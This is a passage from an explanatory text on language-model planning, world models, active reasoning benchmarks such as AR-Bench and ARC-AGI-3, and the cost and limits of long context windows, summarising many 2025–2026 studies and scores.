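Later models have nearly solved the original tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp therefore generated 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, including some Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The results below include models from 2026.

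| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a domain despite the random strings, for instance by identifying the rules as those of the box-pushing game Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

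The lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is less convincing. It comes largely from domains with repetitive actions, such as making sandwiches for a group of children. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, the planner solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini. The planners also ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the language models needed large GPU clusters. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan and note that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan.

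### Kambhampati's position: the model proposes, a checker rejects

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves. He said they retrieve approximate versions of plans in their training data, which would explain why they perform so much worse when the names in a problem are changed. He also pointed out that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so a one-word answer to a hard logical question can't come from a proper derivation.

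Kambhampati also did not expect models to improve by checking their own work. When his group had GPT-4 colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour, it was no better at judging solutions than at producing them. Repeated self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them. He and his colleagues make a similar objection to Tree of Thoughts, the search method that had GPT-4 judge positions in the Game of 24. They found that GPT-4's criticisms in that game were often wrong, and noted that simple arithmetic can check the solutions instead.

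Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example by running the validator. Soft critics, which may be language models themselves, judge matters such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller turns the feedback into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a list of all errors or a suggested repair. People help write the rules for a domain and clarify each problem, but take no part in the loop.

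As Sang and colleagues describe, early agents such as LLM+P gave the whole problem to a classical planner and used the model only as a translator. This approach fails when the problem doesn't fit the planner's language. LLM-Modulo lets the model propose any plan and outputs only plans that have passed the hard critics, but the model may never propose one that passes. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, LLM-Modulo solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems.

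The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest evidence against the claim that language models can't plan. A model that solves 231 tasks written in random strings is doing more than retrieving familiar plans. The argument that models can't plan because they spend a constant time on each token doesn't apply to reasoning models, which spend more computation on harder questions by writing a longer chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipated this point in a footnote, where they object that prompting or training a model to reason this way changes the original question.

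Their design has held up better than their claim about the models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview in the same loop.

| o1-preview | Alone | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 steps or more | 24% | 98% |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 16% |

The checker raised the cost of the Blocksworld set from $52 to $139. But a cheap model with a checker can also do well. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

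A coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and reads the errors works much like LLM-Modulo, with the tests as hard critics. Its guarantee is only as good as the tests, which may, for example, contain the wrong rule for refunds.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that even reasoning models fail completely once problems become complex enough. They used puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The other puzzles were a checkers puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap places, Blocksworld, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's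 agent unless their own agent is present.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model V3. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't prevent the drop to zero.

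*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, replies that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. At roughly eight tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 260,000 tokens, four times the models' output limit. But ten disks need only about 8,000 tokens, and the models already failed at around eight to ten disks. The output limit therefore explains only the failures on the largest puzzles, unless the models stopped early on smaller ones because they predicted they would exceed it.

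The objection about River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted every answer to these versions as a failure. Solution length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing requires search even when the solution is much shorter. In the original study, Claude could solve Hanoi puzzles that took 31 moves but failed on a River Crossing puzzle that took 11.

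The comment also reports that models could write a correct program to print the moves for 15 disks. This is weak evidence of planning, because many textbooks contain such programs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, gave both sides some support. Models had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles this large are easier than they sound because their solutions repeat a short pattern.

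The collapse evidently doesn't happen at one fixed length. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator carrying passengers to their floors. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which makes the plan long but requires little search. The Apple study showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long exact procedures, including when carrying out a plan they already knew, but it didn't establish a limit on reasoning models in general.

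### Simulating an action before taking it

In Blocksworld, the prompt states exactly what each action does. The shop's agent has no such list, so it must predict what an edit will change. A world model predicts what will follow from an action. In the notation used earlier, it estimates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. It can be a separate program or network, or knowledge inside the language model. Yann LeCun proposes a new architecture built around such a model.

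An agent can use a world model to predict the result of each possible action, score the predictions and carry out the best action. It then observes the result before choosing again. This works only if the predictions are good. In one PlanBench test, GPT-4 received a state and a valid sequence of actions and had to predict the final state. It was right in only 31.8% of cases, although the prompt contained all the rules.

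A search program can still make some use of such predictions. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao and colleagues used one language model to propose actions and predict the next state, and Monte Carlo tree search to choose among the branches. With this method, a Llama model with 33 billion weights did about a third better on short Blocksworld problems than GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought.

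Simulation is more useful on live websites, where an agent can't undo a purchase. In WebDreamer (2024), Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the likely result of each possible click, then choose one based on these descriptions. This raised success from about 18% to about 24% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites. An agent that tried different clicks on the site and backtracked reached about 26%, but this kind of search is safe only when the agent can reset the site.

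Developers can also train the model to predict the effects of actions. Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) on execution records of Python programs, which show how each line changes the variables. Codex's published loop has no separate simulation step, so any prediction takes place in the model's reasoning.

Errors in simulation build up, as they do in a long chain of reasoning, because each prediction starts from the one before. An agent that checks its environment after every step starts each prediction from the real state. Janner and colleagues found in 2019 that simulated robots learned best from short forecasts that began in states the robots had reached.

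Comparing more simulated options can make the choice worse, because the agent may pick one that the forecast overrates. This happened with reward models in longer searches. If the agent wrongly predicts that an action will fail, it never tries the action, so it gets no observation that would correct the prediction.

For most of the shop's repair, trying a change is better than predicting its effect, because the agent can run the edited program on a copy of the files and see the exact result within seconds. But the agent can't take back an email to 400 customers about their refunds. Before the agent sends one, a prediction that catches most mistakes is useful, and asking the owner may be better still.

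### Must a capable agent have a world model?

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts well has learned to predict its environment. This holds even if the agent chooses actions by a learned response to each situation, without simulating anything.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent is competent at a wide range of goals, including long sequences of subgoals. For each goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

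The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability $P$. The agent gets a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most $k$ times in $N$ presses, or turn right first and have it open more than $k$ times. Its first turn reveals which outcome it is betting on. When $k$ is small, a competent agent turns right. As $k$ rises, at some value $k^*$ it switches to the left. The switch comes near $NP$, where the two outcomes are about equally likely, so $k^*/N$ is an estimate of $P$. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error:

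$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a full model of the environment. The model is more accurate the more competent the agent is and the longer the goals it can handle. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need to contain such a model.

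The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices. A huge table of correct actions would also satisfy it, so it doesn't show that the agent simulates anything or that its network has a separate part for prediction. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to a great length, and no language-model agent is. Even so, it makes it unlikely that developers can train a broadly capable agent that hasn't learned what its actions do, whether or not they add a separate world model.

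The assumption that the agent sees the full state is especially unrealistic for ordinary work. The shop's owner knows the rule for goods returned in April but hasn't written it down, and the agent can't learn it by predicting how its edits will change the files.

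## Finding out what is missing: active reasoning

The shop's agent can learn the owner's rule for April returns only by asking. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem active reasoning. The model starts with part of the information it needs and has to get the rest from an outside source, such as a person or a database. In passive reasoning, the problem contains everything needed to solve it, as in an AIME question or the Game of 24. A doctor reasons passively when working from a complete case file, and actively when deciding what to ask a new patient and which tests to order.

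People also use "active reasoning" loosely to mean any deliberate thinking. A model that writes 20,000 tokens about an exam question is reasoning actively in this sense, but the stricter definition counts this as passive reasoning because the model gets no new information along the way.

### What makes a question useful

Suppose the agent has eight possible causes for the wrong March totals and considers them equally likely. Entropy measures its uncertainty about the cause $C$ in bits:

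$$H(C) = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

For eight equally likely causes this is 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer $a$:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(C) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(C \mid q, a)$$

If four of the eight possible causes are in the order file and four are in the program, the agent can run the program on a tiny, correct file whose total it already knows. Either result leaves four causes, which reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the test yields 1 bit. A test for one particular cause finds it one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven causes, or 2.81 bits. That leaves 2.46 bits on average, so this test yields only 0.54 bits. Halving the list with each test always finds the cause in three tests, while checking one cause at a time takes 4.4 tests on average and seven at worst.

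The test has to split the probability evenly, not the number of causes. If the agent already assigns a 50% probability to refunds being the cause, a test for refunds alone also yields a full bit.

### When to ask and when to stop

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike. The owner's favourite font may be just as uncertain as the rule for returns, but it makes no difference to the totals. Questions also take up the owner's time. For a question that would settle a matter completely, the agent should ask if

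$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \times \text{cost of a wrong guess} > \text{cost of asking}$$

If the agent is 80% sure that returns count against April, and a wrong guess would waste an hour of the owner's time, then guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so a question that takes two minutes is worth asking. At 99%, the expected loss falls to 36 seconds, and the agent should proceed and mention its assumption in the final message. The agent can use the same comparison to decide when to stop asking. This only works if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 99% sure but right only 80% of the time will skip questions it should have asked.

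### AR-Bench

Zhou and colleagues built AR-Bench, a set of 6,040 puzzles, to measure how well models ask for missing information. It has three kinds of puzzle, with 100 of each set aside for testing.

- In *detective cases*, the model questions five suspects and names the murderer. Some suspects help, and others try to mislead it.
- In *situation puzzles*, the model gets a strange event, such as a letter from Emma dated a week after her funeral. It asks yes-or-no questions and then explains what happened.
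- In *guessing numbers*, the model looks for a secret number with four different digits. After each guess it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

The model gets 25 rounds. Llama 3.1 405B, which has the full story, plays the suspects and, in the situation puzzles, the judge. An ordinary function answers the number guesses. Zhou and colleagues labelled 200 of GPT-4o's questions by hand and found that the judge had answered 96% of them correctly. Human players of a similar game asked more ambiguous questions, and the judge answered 84% of those correctly.

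| Score, in % | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Guessing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, small sample | 80 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 54 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 51 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19 | 34 | 0 |

A random choice of suspect would be right 20% of the time. The situation-puzzle score measures how many characters an explanation shares with the official solution. This measure is crude, which probably explains the low human score. With 100 puzzles per column, gaps of about ten points between models may be due to chance.

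The number game gives the clearest result. There are 5,040 possible numbers, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty, and the first guess yields about 2.8 bits. A conventional program can always find the number within seven guesses, but GPT-4o failed in 65% of games with 25 guesses. It misunderstood the feedback in 61% of its failures, and models often repeated digits that earlier answers had ruled out.

Larger Llama models did better on all three tasks. To see how much of the improvement came from asking questions and how much from drawing conclusions, Zhou and colleagues gave several models the same finished transcripts. GPT-4o found 8% of the numbers when given Llama 3.1 70B's guesses, and the smallest Llama found 7%. GPT-4o had found 35% with its own guesses, so its advantage in this game came almost entirely from choosing better ones. Drawing conclusions also mattered in the situation puzzles, where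 GPT-4o scored 50 and the smallest Llama scored 34 from the same transcripts.

More rounds helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues also tracked how many of a puzzle's key facts the model had uncovered or, in the number game, how close its guess was. On average, this score rose by 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. Llama 3.1 70B found 8% of the numbers with 25 rounds and 18% with 100, but its situation-puzzle score barely moved. Its detective score with 100 rounds was 37%, lower than both of the figures Zhou and colleagues give for 25 rounds, 40% and 55%.

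### The remedies that Zhou and colleagues tried

They conclude that the usual ways of improving a model bring little or no benefit here. Their own figures are less uniform than that.

| Score, in % (Llama 3.1 8B / 70B) | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Guessing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31 / 40 | 43 / 54 | 0 / 8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 32 / 61 | 55 / 67 | 0 / 9 |
| Examples and written advice | 27 / 55 | 54 / 67 | 0 / 10 |
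| Tree of Thoughts | 45 / 40 | 53 / 52 | 2 / 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62 / 59 | 39 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
| Preference tuning | 39 / 53 | 40 / 47 | 1 / 6 |

Examples in the prompt clearly helped the larger model with the first two tasks. Fine-tuning doubled the smaller model's detective score, but the model uncovered fewer of the key facts (35%, down from 43%). It may have learned which kind of suspect tends to be guilty in these machine-written stories rather than how to ask useful questions. The training data may be part of the problem, since it consisted of questions by the small Llama model without the reasoning behind them.

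Zhou and colleagues also tried two methods designed for active reasoning on the smaller model. Proactive CoT, which prompts the model to work out what is unclear before it asks, added four points on the situation puzzles and nothing elsewhere. Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates the answers to several candidate questions and picks the one that should reduce uncertainty most, much like the calculation above. It got only 10% of the detective cases right, half the rate of random guessing. The method also needs a list of possible answers to eliminate, which situation puzzles don't have.

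These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. But in the OSWorld 2.0 tests of June 2026, agents still guessed when they should have asked the user.

### Training models to ask

Zhou and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning that rewards only the final solution, so that nobody has to label individual questions. A small penalty per question would teach the model when to stop asking. Suppose a correct solution gives a reward of 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. If the answer to one question would let the model solve the problem, asking gives a reward of 0.9, while guessing gives an expected reward equal to the probability of being right. The model should therefore ask whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 90%, and it can learn to do so from the rewards without doing this calculation.

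Several projects now train models along these lines. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains a model over several turns to either solve a problem or request a missing premise. Some of the problems are complete, and others have a premise removed. A model that practised only on incomplete problems could learn to ask every time. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both the timing and the content of questions, and has the model mark its questions separately from its private reasoning. It reports more completed tasks and shorter dialogues. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases its training on a form of information gain, while *BALAR* (2026) uses a Bayesian loop, in which each answer updates the probabilities of the remaining possibilities.

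### Exploring by acting

An agent can also get missing information from its environment by running a test. If the shop's agent makes an order file with one sale of 100 and one refund of 20, and the report prints a total of 120 instead of 80, the agent has found the refund error without asking anyone.

That experiment is easy to design once the agent suspects refunds. Exploring is much harder when the agent doesn't know the possibilities, or even what its goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, built the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of exploration. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and gets no instructions and no goal. In one maze-like game, the player has to find out what the guards and moving patrols do.

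Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private for official tests and another 55 are private for a competition.

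The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. *OPINE-World* (2026) sets out the formula. If a typical person needs $b$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, a completed level earns

$$z = \min\left(\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2,\; 1.15\right)$$

and an unfinished one earns nothing. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. An agent that completes the first three of six levels with twice as many actions as a person earns $0.25 \times (1+2+3)/21$, or about 7%. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of progress. An agent that tries everything and needs ten times as many actions gets 1% of the credit for a level. In the 2025 preview, by contrast, exhaustive search could pay off. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the organisers ranked agents by levels completed, used the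 number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation changed its human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and revised 15 games. After rescoring, the best result from the March release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%.

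On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it gets long.

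| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores far higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Oddly, in the Standard harness Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that writes no private reasoning has less information to lose between turns, but that is a guess.

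OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People have solved every game, though not every person solved every level.

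Both harnesses return the same observation after the same action, so the gap between them comes mostly from how well each keeps what the agent has found out. An agent that forgets why it rejected an explanation has to take more actions to reject it again.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general settings open to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and treats the Standard one as the like-for-like comparison between companies. The record Standard score rose from 30.16% to 62.7% between July and September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production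 SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* has since claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, a self-reported result.

### Learning to explore, or learning this kind of game?

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models that worked out the rules usually played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions even when they solved a game. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a solver for the maze game, added rules for combat and patrols as it discovered them, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

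The games are still much better defined than most work, because their rules are fixed, their goals are definite, and a player can discover everything by playing. None of them requires the agent to ask a person anything, so AR-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 test different parts of the same ability.

Developers have also had months to prepare for the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the games became public, and that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its gain. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says the results fit training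 on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out six weeks after Opus 5, so the same doubt applies to its scores.

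## Long context: how much a model can keep in view

Preserving more of the record nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But a longer record takes more compute to process and is harder for the model to use well.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Several 2026 models have windows of a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that an average run of ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a piece of software from scratch, produces several hundred thousand tokens.

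### Why a long record is expensive

In each layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process token $t$, the layer multiplies its query by the key of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

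This operation is called attention, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. When the shop's agent reasons about refunds, attention can give a large weight to the rows the agent printed 80 steps earlier. But a text of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ pairs to compare, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

A new token doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache (short for key and value). This cache is what providers reuse between turns. A layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the storage comes to

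$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number needs $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680$ bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, per token. A 105,000-token record, the length reached after 100 turns in the earlier example, takes 34 gigabytes. A million tokens take 328 gigabytes, about four times the memory of an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip. That is for a single user and doesn't include the model's weights.

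Agents make this worse because they read far more than they write. If the cache is gone by the time a tool result arrives, the model has to process the whole record again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, reports that storing and moving these caches is an increasingly prominent bottleneck as attention requires less computation.

### Stretching the positions

Models usually learn from short texts first, so a longer window raises the problem of unfamiliar positions. Most current models mark positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair $i$ of the token at position $m$ by the angle

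$$m\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their positions in the text. With $d = 128$, the fastest pair of dimensions completes a full turn in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens covers only the first 27 degrees of that slow turn, and the model often fails at larger angles.

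Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides all positions by a constant. Dividing by 8 fits 32,768 tokens into the range the model was trained on, but it also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns only an eighth as far per token. YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published the same year, stretches the slow pairs, leaves the fast ones unchanged and blends the two treatments for those in between. After brief further training, the model can handle the longer text, but it is less precise about long distances, and attention takes as much computation as before.

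### Cheaper kinds of attention

A model needs less memory if some of its layers read only the nearby text. If every second layer of the 80-layer model had a window of 4,096 tokens, storage for a million tokens would fall from 328 to about 165 gigabytes. Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI, alternates such local layers with global ones that span the whole context. Local layers can't look up a distant fact directly, so all long-range information has to pass through the global ones. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Trinity was trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens but still reliably found facts planted in texts of 512,000.

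With sparse attention, a layer attends to only selected parts of the distant text. In some layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each small group of neighbouring tokens is merged into one stored entry. A scoring step called the indexer, which takes little compute, then selects the entries that seem most relevant to the current token, and full attention runs only on those. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 ordinary key-value heads of size 128, as in the worked example.

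DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by letting several layers share one and storing it in 4-bit numbers. Apart from a small store for recent text, the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or under a gigabyte for a million tokens. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million increases the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The model also computes the upper layers' long-range keys and values from the output of the middle layer, so most input tokens can skip the upper half of the network.

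The model loses some detail in return for these savings. A merged entry may not preserve every digit of an order number, and the model can't use an entry that the indexer skips. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal, but that claim is based on its own tests.

A state-space layer stores no list of past tokens at all. It carries a state $h$ of fixed size and updates it with each token $x_t$, roughly as

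$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

A state-space model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while its memory stays the same size. But a fixed number of values can't preserve every order number in a long file. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* says that pure state-space models can struggle to find one specific fact in a long context. Nemotron 3 therefore uses Mamba-2, a state-space design, for most of the sequence processing and places attention layers at intervals for exact recall. The attention layers still need a cache that grows with the text.

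### The advertised window and the usable one

A model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily use them well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that the models of the time answered questions best when the relevant document came first or last in the prompt, and markedly worse when it was in the middle. The same year, Greg Kamradt popularised the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text.

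Strong models now pass needle-in-a-haystack tests, which ask a model to find a fact hidden in a long text. RULER, from 2024, made these tests harder by hiding several facts and asking models to trace variables and count words. NVIDIA reports RULER scores at a million tokens of 95% for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

Harder tests give less encouraging results. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight abilities, including retrieval, code understanding and recall of long conversations. It measured seven of these at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged the scores over two length ranges.

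| ATLAS score, out of 100 | 8K–128K tokens | 8K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 |

The table understates the decline, because the eighth ability has a fixed score that counts equally in both columns. Scores on some individual abilities fell much further. On retrieval with eight needles, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 85 to 50 and GPT-5.2 from 88 to 47, although GPT-5.2 still scored 98 at learning a task from labelled examples. Some of these losses occurred because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text longer than a model's window, and GPT-5.2's window is only 400,000 tokens. Gemini accepts a million, so its decline is better evidence that models use long texts less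 well.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a model may have to do with a long text. In recall, the model has to find an answer that is somewhere in the text. In state tracking, it has to work out the current state from a series of changes, as with the swapped cups in the discussion of chain of thought. In pattern learning, it has to infer a tendency from many examples, for instance to predict a particular chess player's next move.

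At 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had near-perfect recall, but on tasks involving cups, piles of coins and a simulated stock market's list of orders, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Across the wider set of models, scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by up to 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models did not improve at pattern learning with longer inputs, even though these contain more examples to learn from.

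Reasoning models could write only about 16,000 extra tokens, which can be too few to write out every swap in a long list. One Qwen model was still listing swaps when its budget ran out, but doubling the budget to 32,000 brought little further gain. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on code, while the shop's agent could open the edited program and read its current state. State tracking is therefore less of a problem for coding agents than the scores suggest. Agents doing office work would rarely have the same advantage, because few offices keep their current state in a file that an agent can open.

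Long inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000. One model showed no loss, so the decline isn't inevitable at 128,000 tokens.

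### What harnesses do instead

If extra text hurts performance, removing some of it can help. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 did better when the harness limited its context, even to 10,000 tokens. It still did worse than when it received the whole request in a single turn.

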